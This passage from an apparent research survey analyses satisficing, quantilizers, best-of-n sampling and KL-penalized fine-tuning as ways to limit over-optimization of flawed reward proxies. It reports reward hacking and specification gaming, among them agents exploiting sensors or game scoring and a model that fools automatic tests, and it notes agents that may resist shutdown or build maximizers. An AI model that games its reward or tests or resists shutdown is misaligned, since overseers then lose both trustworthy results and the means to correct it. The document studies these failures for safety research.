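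The safety criterion also has to identify power correctly, which was easy in this example. The table also does not show that the agent is harmless when it stays on, since it then takes an outcome worth 1 or 10, whatever else that outcome involves. Heitzig does not claim that aspirations alone make an agent safe, and agrees that conflicts between an agent's task and people's other goals are a separate problem. An agent with a fixed target of a trillion paperclips might still try to stop people from interfering, and Heitzig thinks such a system should refuse the task.

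The theorem is also limited because it counts rearrangements of a goal, and developers do not choose goals by shuffling values at random. The result would matter less if they could reliably pick goals from the minority that favour shutdown.

### Holding a language model's scores at chosen levels

SatisfIA's algorithms plan with an explicit world model, which a language model does not provide in that form. Researchers have nevertheless applied similar ideas to fine-tuning. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, train a language model to bring the average score from each of several reward models to a chosen level instead of raising it as far as possible. (A reward model is a program that scores outputs during training.)

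The method gives each reward model a weight w and adjusts it during training:

w ← w + η · (chosen level − average score)

where η sets the size of the adjustment. While the score is too low, the weight grows and training pushes the score up. If the score goes above the level, the weight falls and can become negative, so training pushes the score down again. This is integral action, as in a thermostat, with the weight in place of the heater's power. It can also wind up if the level is unattainable, so Moskovitz and colleagues keep the weights within fixed limits.

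The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question. A separate evaluation score, which combined several measures of quality, stood in for the true value. Under ordinary training, this score rose at first and then fell as the two rewards kept rising. They set their targets at the reward levels where the evaluation score peaked. Models held near those levels scored better on the evaluation than models trained to maximize the rewards.

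Because the two rewards were correlated, the best level for one depended on the other, and targets chosen by looking at each reward separately would have been wrong. Finding the right targets normally takes several training runs, so the researchers also developed a version that searches for them within a single run, repeatedly adjusting them to improve the evaluation score.

The search that chooses the target levels is itself a maximizer, like the slower layer that chooses setpoints in a chemical plant. The method therefore needs an evaluation score that is more reliable than the rewards and can be used at least occasionally. The search can exploit any faults in that score. As with other targets, the agent can also still gain from errors in the rewards when they are below the chosen levels.

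In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) apply thresholds while the language model is writing, without fine-tuning it. At each step, their method, SITAlign, takes the most likely next words and estimates how a reply continuing with each one would score on several rewards. It then favours words that raise a main reward, such as helpfulness, as long as the other rewards, such as harmlessness, stay above their thresholds. The weight on each of these other rewards depends on how hard its threshold is to meet.

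SITAlign met the harmlessness threshold on prompts designed to test both helpfulness and harmlessness. The share of its replies that GPT-4 judged at least as helpful as the alternative was 22.3 percent higher than for the best earlier method for combining several rewards. Users can change a threshold without retraining the model.

SITAlign only partly matches targets, because it still maximizes the main reward. If the helpfulness score wrongly favors long or flattering replies, the thresholds on other rewards do not limit the effect of that error. The thresholds are also only minimums, so the harmlessness score can rise far above its threshold if a useless but inoffensive reply happens to score well on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

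## Choosing at random from the best few per cent of actions

The satisficing agents of the previous section could accept a destructive plan because their instructions did not distinguish ordinary plans from bizarre ones. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does, called a quantilizer. It starts from a reference distribution of actions, such as how often a person might take each action in the same situation. It ranks these actions by their expected proxy value and draws one at random from the top fraction q.

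If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the reference. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions found in the reference. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market. A maximizer might cause a crash if that paid well, while a quantilizer would mostly trade the way successful human traders do.

### A limit on unknown costs

Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the reference, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer never takes actions below the top fraction, and it multiplies the probability of those inside it by 1/q so that they add up to 1. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left.) For every action, therefore,

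Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under γ

This holds even if nobody knows what the cost is. Suppose that the most profitable trade would crash the market, and that the reference distribution picks it one time in a million. A maximizer would always make that trade, while a quantilizer with q at 1 percent would make it with a probability of at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in ten thousand.

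A smaller q brings more profit and more risk. Suppose that ordinary trades earn anything from 0 to 100, with equal probability, and that a crash does 1,000,000 of damage:

| q | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Profit minus expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 100,000 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1 in 1,000 | −900 |

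Someone who watches only the profit will see it rise with every cut in q. Demski and Garrabrant caution that adjusting such a parameter seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. The best q here is about 0.14, but the designers can't calculate it because they don't know the size and frequency of the damage.

Taylor also proved that, for a given limit on risk, no other rule gets a higher expected proxy. Suppose the designers require that expected cost never exceed 1/q times its value under the reference, whatever each action's cost turns out to be. Then no action may be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference, because all of the cost might lie in that one action. A quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy under this ceiling because it gives the best action as much probability as the ceiling allows, then the next best, and so on until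 the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes q as given, so the designers still have to decide how much extra risk they will accept.

A more familiar compromise is to maximize a weighted sum of the proxy and a bonus for acting like a human. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that such algorithms can settle on a single action. If actions vary continuously, any single action has zero probability under the reference, so there is no limit to the harm it might do.

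### What the reference has to be like

The bound is only relative to the harm that ordinary actions cause, so if they lead to disaster once in 50 cases, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent could cause one every time. For the bound to be useful, the harm has to be much rarer in the reference than q. The choice of reference also affects whether an agent tends to avoid shutdown, since the retargetability theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers quantilizers whose reference makes all outcomes equally likely.

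MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose that half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of good that the proxy leaves out, and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. An agent that follows the reference distribution does as much good as harm on average, but a quantilizer with q at 0.5 might draw only from the harmful half. Its expected harm would then be 1,000 instead of 500, which is within the bound, but there would be no good to offset it.

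Carey finds that the best guarantee in such cases depends on how much good and harm the proxy can leave out. If both can be unlimited, only exact imitation of the reference guarantees anything. If only the good can be unlimited, either imitation or maximization gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If only the harm can be unlimited, quantilizers give the best guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with a faulty proxy, using recordings of human play as the reference. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate the highest-scoring recordings. In one game, a simulated hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, and a maximizer made the robot lean until it fell over. In another, a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce and score indefinitely.

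The quantilizers got a higher true score than the maximizers in all three games, but imitating all the recordings worked almost as well or better. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q at 1 percent, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only in pinball. These networks only approximate a quantilizer, so the results are better evidence of the danger of maximizing a bad proxy than of the value of the top fraction.

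The bound also applies to one objection to satisficing, that an agent may build a maximizer to do its work. If people rarely do this, a quantilizer will rarely do it either. However, Demski and Garrabrant observe that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the same rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. If its reference is the behaviour of programmers, writing a program that maximizes something may be an ordinary action.

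### One plan or many separate steps

Most tasks take more than one action, and a quantilizer that chooses each action separately loses much of its protection. Suppose that a disaster requires six particular actions in a row, each with a probability of 0.1 under the reference. The reference produces this sequence once in a million attempts. If each of the six actions is also the best-scoring tenth at its step, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 takes all of them with certainty. In general, over T steps the probability of a sequence can grow by a factor of up to

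(1/q)^T

which here is a million. If the agent instead ranks whole plans and draws one from the top tenth, the probability of the disaster is at most one in 100,000, however many steps the plan has.

Selecting among whole plans raises the proxy much less than selecting each action separately. Suppose a plan consists of 100 trades, each earning between 0 and 100. Choosing each trade from the top tenth gives an average of 95 per trade. Choosing a whole plan from the top tenth gives only about 55 per trade, compared with 50 for the reference, because good and bad trades mostly cancel out over a long plan.

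Separate choices are less dangerous when each step does its own harm and has no effect on later steps, because the total harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference. The larger factor applies to harms that come from a combination of steps, and designers may not know in advance which kind of harm they face.

### Agents with corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilization to agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot can't tell from rewards alone whether the reward is an error or the shower really is the best place to be. Everitt and colleagues prove that without some assumption about the errors, no agent can reliably do well.

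"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" assumes that only a small share f of states is corrupt. Its agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. The reference distribution is therefore uniform over states, and the reward threshold δ replaces the fraction q.

Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the proof assumes that high rewards are plentiful, so that at least a share 1 − δ of states passes the threshold. The agent then picks a corrupt state with a probability of at most f / (1 − δ), and its average true reward is at least

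δ · (1 − f / (1 − δ))

This is highest when δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the best threshold is 0.968 and the agent loses at most 0.06 of the available reward. A maximizer can lose almost all of it, because the highest observed reward may be in a corrupt state.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the other tiles 0.1. The average true rewards over 100 runs were:

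| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximizes reward, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Its softmax version, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher values, did little better. The quantilizing agents usually did far better, though their results varied widely between runs. With one goal tile, the formula's recommended threshold of 0.8 gave the worst result of the three. The proof doesn't cover this grid, because most tiles have a low reward.

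In most real tasks an agent can't earn reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies. But if a thousand high-scoring policies all collect their reward from the same corrupt state, choosing one of them at random gives no protection. Everitt and colleagues prove a weaker bound for an agent that avoids this by choosing policies that get their rewards from different states. They describe this agent as unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every policy first.

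They are more hopeful about a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning, so a quantilizer could accept a slightly lower score and choose from a large range of winning routes.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers often apply a similar rule to language models, mostly to improve answers rather than for safety. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n replies to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The reference distribution is the model's ordinary output.

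A reply can win only if the model writes it at least once in n attempts. Its probability is therefore at most n times what it would be in a single attempt, and best-of-n has the same bound on hidden costs as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each reply. Let F be the chance that a single attempt scores no higher than that reply, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two replies have the same score, the reply wins with probability

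Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

They also prove that the KL divergence from the original model is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 3.6 for n = 100. Many earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. It can be far too high, since a model with only two equally likely replies can never move further than ln 2, or 0.69, however large n is.

A quantilizer that draws from the top 1 percent of replies and best-of-100 sampling both make any reply at most 100 times as likely as it is under the original model. The quantilizer's replies score higher, averaging the 99.5th percentile of the reward model's scores, compared with the 99.0th for best-of-100. The quantilizer also moves further from the original model, with a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. Best-of-n is easier to use because it doesn't require working out where the top 1 percent begins.

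### Over-optimization as n grows

The winning reply's percentile u has the density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so a larger n puts more weight on the very highest scores. If those scores are misleading, more samples eventually make the answers worse. Suppose that a reply's true value equals its percentile, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5 percent of replies have fooled the reward model and are worth nothing:

| n | True value, best-of-n | True value, quantilizer with q = 1/n |
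|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 |

Both rules help at first and then do harm. The quantilizer reaches the higher peak, but it fails completely once q falls to 5 percent, because every reply in the top fraction is then worthless.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the true value under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise to a peak and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who knows the true value of a sample of replies can therefore search for the peak using the researchers' algorithm, HedgeTune. Without such a sample, the developer can't tell from the reward model's scores that the peak has passed, because the scores keep rising.

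How fast the damage can grow depends on the quality of the reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss is at least proportional to the reward model's typical error times the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples double this lower bound. For problems with a checkable answer, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme value theory to work out when more samples keep helping and when they lead to reward hacking. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking, before deployment, how reliable the reward model's highest scores are. This check also needs independent knowledge of which answers are right.

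One remedy is to choose less greedily among the n replies. Soft best-of-n picks each reply with a probability proportional to exp(λ · score), so a small λ makes the choice nearly even and a very large one gives ordinary best-of-n. The factor of n still limits hidden harm, because the rule can only pick replies the model has written. Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 replies to one prompt, after adding errors to the reward model's scores for its top-scoring replies. When only the top 5 percent had errors, a well-chosen λ raised the true reward by about 10 percent over ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onward. They also propose drawing a random number of samples, which closely approximates an exponential reweighting of the model's outputs.

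The gains were smaller in a test on robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied soft selection to 75 candidate actions in 60 test cases. Moderate settings did better than always choosing the top-scoring action, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

Other remedies change the scores or the reference. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models, calibrates their weights and adjusts how random the original model is. This reduced reward hacking in mathematics and in questions about images. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge replies by how often they win a comparison instead of by their average true reward. They find that best-of-n is still open to reward hacking by this standard,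 and give a variant that provably removes it.

### Exploits inside the top fraction

None of these rules can exclude an exploit the reference already contains and the proxy ranks highly. Suppose a model cheats in 4.1 percent of its attempts at some task, the rate Gray Swan found for Claude Fable 5.2, and that cheating always earns the top score. The best of 20 attempts is then a cheat 57 percent of the time, and a quantilizer with q at 1 percent always cheats. Training that rewards cheating makes this worse by putting more exploits into the reference.

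People who know the rule can do the same. A comment on *when to use quantilization* considers teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. A school could hire at random from the teachers above some score, which works if only a limited amount of their measured performance is counterfeit. But a reply points out that every teacher might exploit the test as far as possible, and then nothing limits how much is counterfeit. The bound assumes a fixed reference, which the teachers change by exploiting the test.

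Quantilizers work poorly on very hard tasks, even when exploits are rare. Suppose a model honestly solves a programming problem once in 100,000 attempts and fools the automatic test once in 10,000. With q at 1 percent, the quantilizer passes the test only 1.1 percent of the time, so it is fairly safe but almost useless. Reducing q to 0.011 percent makes it pass every time, but 91 percent of those passes are cheats. No choice of q improves the ratio of ten cheats to each honest solution, because the test gives both the same score.

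## Fine-tuning a language model with a penalty for drifting from the original

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any one action can become. Developers who fine-tune language models usually use a softer restraint, a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. This penalty is a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to score well on a reward model fitted to people's preferences.

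### The objective and the distribution it aims at

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives reply y, π(y) the probability under the fine-tuned model, and U(y) the reward, which is a proxy. Training maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) · U(y) − β · D(π‖π₀)

where β is the price of drifting. Writing out the divergence turns this into

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [U(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

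To find the best policy, define a new distribution that reweights the original model by exp(U/β):

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β) over all replies, so the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives U(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z. When this replaces U(y) in the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · D(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the divergence from π*, which is a form of distribution matching. The divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so the best policy is π*.

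The objective also has an interior optimum. Once the model matches π*, the quantity in square brackets is β · ln Z for every reply, so shifting probability from one reply to another gains nothing. But unlike a thermostat's setpoint, which does not depend on its sensor, this target depends on the reward. If an error raises a reply's reward by X, the reply's weight in the target is multiplied by exp(X/β). An error of 0.1 multiplies the weight by 2.7 when β is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.01.

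### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the recipe works because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the reply with the highest reward. They call this distribution collapse and point out that it would occur even with a perfect reward. Someone who asks a model for many stories does not want the same one every time, even if it is the best. Researchers who maximized reward alone saw text become repetitive and less fluent in translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks.

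In the Bayesian reading, the original model is the prior, meaning the probabilities before any evidence. The factor exp(U/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior, meaning the updated probabilities. If two replies start out equally likely and the first has a reward higher by β · ln 3, the evidence favours the first by three to one, and the posterior probabilities are 75 and 25 percent. Training a network to approximate such a posterior is called variational inference.

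This view separates the choice of which distribution the model should have from the choice of how to get it there, while reinforcement learning combines the two. A developer can specify a bad target, or training can fail to reach a good one. Korbak and colleagues also note that other methods minimize a divergence without maximizing any reward and work about as well, which supports their argument.

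As Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, the reward can be unreliable even if it is called "evidence". The data behind it are noisy. In two well-known projects, annotators comparing the same replies agreed with each other only 68 and 72 percent of the time.

### An exploit that starts at 2 percent

The economist Joshua Gans gives a small example of a target that contains an exploit. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), a model has three possible replies to a prompt. Their true value is their acceptability, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is 60 percent acceptability and 40 percent a spurious feature that the third reply has in abundance:

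| Reply | Original probability | Acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward looks trustworthy on the original model's output, where its correlation with acceptability is 0.88. The formula for π* gives the result of perfect training at each β:

| β | Share of bad replies | Mean reward | Mean acceptability | KL divergence |
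|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 6.1% | 0.617 | 0.861 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from the mediocre reply to the good one, and acceptability rises. Once the mediocre reply has almost no probability left, training can only increase the reward further by moving probability from the good reply to the bad one. Acceptability peaks at about 0.86 when β is near 0.035 and falls to 0.4 as β approaches zero. As with best-of-n sampling, the mean reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

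### Over-optimization curves

Researchers had seen this rise and fall in real training, but measuring it with human judges was expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model. They trained a proxy reward model on its preferences, optimized a language model against the proxy and measured the gold model's score. That score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, levelled off and then declined.

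The target distribution explains the square root in a simple case. Suppose that the rewards of the original model's replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Reweighting by exp(U/β) moves the whole curve up by σ²/β without changing its width, and the divergence is σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain in reward = σ · √(2 · KL divergence)

so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

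How far a developer can safely go depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat fine-tuning as choosing among replies whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve. The chooser knows only the results of M comparisons between pairs of replies, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of all replies relevant. They prove that with a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

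σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit is the square-root law again. The second comes from the data, because the comparisons contain no information about replies they leave out. If pM is 300, the logarithm is 6.4 and the gain is at most 3.6σ. Ten times as much data raises that maximum only to 4.2σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with ln(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one allows over-optimization.

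They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons across 1,000 prompts. The predicted growth with the square root of ln M accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance and fitted better than linear or plain square-root growth. As in Gao and colleagues' study, the gold model was a program, so the results do not cover errors that people and the gold model share.

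Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that quality again declines when the model drifts far from the original, sometimes before training has gone through the data once. These methods still optimize a proxy, because a limited set of recorded choices stands in for what people want.

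### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a single reply can become. Raising a one-in-a-million reply to one in a hundred makes it 10,000 times as likely, but the divergence is only 0.08. If the reward for that reply is large enough, the gain in expected reward outweighs the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when the reward gained this way has no limit.

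The answer depends on the tail of the reward's distribution under the original model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(at) · P(U > t) grows without limit for every positive a. Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that raises the total probability of rewards above t to c/t and scales down everything else. Those rewards are all larger than t, so they contribute at least c to the average. For large t, the divergence is roughly

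(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t grows. With c = 10, two example tails give:

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL divergence if P(U > t) = 1/t³ | KL divergence if P(U > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

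Each policy raises the average reward by at least 10. Under the heavy tail, this takes very little divergence, because successive policies earn larger rewards less often. Since c can be any number, a policy can reach any average reward at any positive divergence, however small. The proof also applies to language models, because a model generates its reply one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

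If the true value V has a light tail, a policy with almost no divergence from the original must have almost the same average V. The proxy can therefore be arbitrarily high while the true value stays almost unchanged, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the target has the same average true value as it would with a perfect reward. With U = V + X, the weight exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), and independence lets the second factor cancel from the average of V. For bell curves, that average rises by var(V)/β. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average grows without limit as β approaches zero if V has no upper limit.

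This result requires the error to be independent of V. In one of their counterexamples, V follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The error follows a bell curve with standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V, yet the options with the highest proxy values are mediocre ones with large errors. Gans's example fails for a similar reason. Its reward never exceeds 0.64, so there is no heavy tail, but the worst reply has the largest error.

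### Accepting anything above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues also study a rule with no KL penalty, which picks at random from the options whose proxy is at least t. They note that it could describe a satisficing agent. If the error X is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value V, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options as t rises. This happens because almost every very high proxy value comes from a huge error.

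If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, the average true value keeps rising as the threshold rises. The result concerns the limit of very high thresholds, so it isn't an argument against a modest aspiration level. But it does show that the catastrophe is not specific to KL divergence.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

To find out, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or fragments of words) approximately followed a bell curve. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model did too, but its results on random tokens were ambiguous.

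Sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. A heavy-tailed reward would instead allow a large gain for little divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

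If the errors in these models were both light-tailed and independent of quality, over-optimization should not occur, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, with large errors tending to occur in replies that have features people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why fine-tuning on faulty rewards has worked as well as it has.

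The heavy-tail theorem proves only that bad policies with high scores exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect trouble if developers adjust β to hold the divergence near a chosen value, which is in effect a setpoint for drift. To make its exploits more extreme without drifting further, a model must either exploit less often or write worse replies when it isn't exploiting. Those worse replies reduce its reward less when most of the reward comes from exploits.

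Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce an error when the tail is real. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so a capped reward would penalize a trading agent equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

### Why the target itself lacks variety

Fine-tuned models often give less varied answers than the originals. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how training on problems with checkable answers often makes a model more likely to succeed in one attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that even perfect training would often have this effect, because the target is itself concentrated on one kind of answer.

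Their argument uses the ratio between the target probabilities of two replies, a and b. The constant Z cancels, leaving

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π₀(a) / π₀(b)) · exp((U(a) − U(b)) / β)

Suppose the original model gives both replies equally often and reply a's reward is higher by 0.1. With β at 0.001, a common setting, the target makes reply a more likely than the other by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁴³. Small differences in reward, which may be noise in the reward model, then almost entirely determine the target's probabilities.

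*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because every reply the original model can give keeps a probability above zero. Both claims are correct, but a reply with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that maximizing average reward creates the pressure towards collapse and that the penalty only opposes it.

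When two replies earn the same reward, as two correct proofs usually do, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio stays as it was in the original model. No choice of β helps the rarer proof catch up. If the rarer reply has the higher reward, the two become equally likely at

β = (U(b) − U(a)) / (ln π₀(a) − ln π₀(b))

where b is the rarer one. In Gans's example, the bad reply draws level with the good one at β = 0.02 / ln(0.49/0.02), or about 0.006, and dominates below that.

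In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small language model equally for answering "1" or "2". With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one answer, usually "1", which the original model favoured. The ratio formula explains a continuing preference for "1", but it explains the complete loss of the other answer only if the original model hardly ever gave it. Imperfect training probably contributed as well.

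Reversing the order of the two distributions in the penalty, to D(π₀‖π), produces a different family of targets, but GX-Chen and colleagues find that these also tend to concentrate under common settings. Li and colleagues, by contrast, consider the choice of divergence crucial to solving the problem and think it has been neglected.

### A reward adjustment that restores variety

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the target includes every good reply. They set a threshold for a good reply and pick as an anchor z the good reply that the original model gives most often. Replies below the threshold keep their reward, while each reply y at or above it gets

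U(z) + β · (ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y))

Rarer replies get larger bonuses. In the target, the bonus exactly cancels a reply's low original probability, so all good replies become equally likely.

With this adjustment, many runs of the "1" or "2" experiment gave both answers about equally often. The researchers also trained a model on open-ended questions and scored its answers with a second reward model that they had not used in training. The adjusted versions scored 1.45 and 1.60, compared with 1.28 and 1.32 for two standard methods. Most measures of variety improved too. The gains were smaller in a search for drug molecules.

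However, the adjustment weakens protection against exploits. The ordinary target holds back replies that the original model rarely gives, but the adjustment removes this restraint for any reply above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 in Gans's example, both the good and the bad reply count as good. At β = 0.1, the bad reply's share rises from 3.8 to 44.5 percent, and mean acceptability falls from 0.82 to 0.64. The result resembles a satisficer that chooses evenly among acceptable options, so its safety is limited by the worst reply that passes the threshold.

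Neither target can include a reply that the original model gives zero probability. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) observe in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that reweighting a fixed reference can only preserve or rebalance kinds of behaviour that the reference already contains. This rules out both entirely new exploits and entirely new solutions.

### Penalizing the states an agent visits

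Changing a single action can put an agent acting in the world in very different circumstances. Suppose a robot at a fork normally turns left 99 times out of 100. A new policy always turns right, then does whatever the original would have done there for the next 1,000 steps. Only one decision has changed, so the KL divergence between the policies' actions averages less than 0.005 per step. Yet the robot now spends nearly all its time on the right-hand path, where it used to spend 1 percent of its time.

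For this reason, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed penalizing changes in occupancy, the share of time that an agent spends in each combination of state and action. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe and extend the method. It measures the change by the chi-squared divergence

χ² = Σ (μ(s) − μ₀(s))² / μ₀(s)

where μ and μ₀ are the new and original shares for each combination s. For the robot at the fork, χ² is about 99. The penalty is proportional to √χ².

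The choice of divergence matters as much as the choice of what to measure, since Kwa and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to a KL penalty on states. With χ², the average of any quantity can rise by at most its original standard deviation times √χ². An error with a finite standard deviation therefore can't produce an enormous reward with almost no penalty. The first policy in the heavy-tail table has a KL divergence of only 0.15, but its √χ² is about 316.

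Laidlaw and colleagues use a heavier penalty when the proxy is less correlated with the true reward. They assume the two have a correlation ρ on the reference policy's behaviour, and define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy until the true reward falls below that of the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the true reward were the least favourable one consistent with ρ. Let m be the new policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They prove that the true reward improves by at least

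ρ · m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²)

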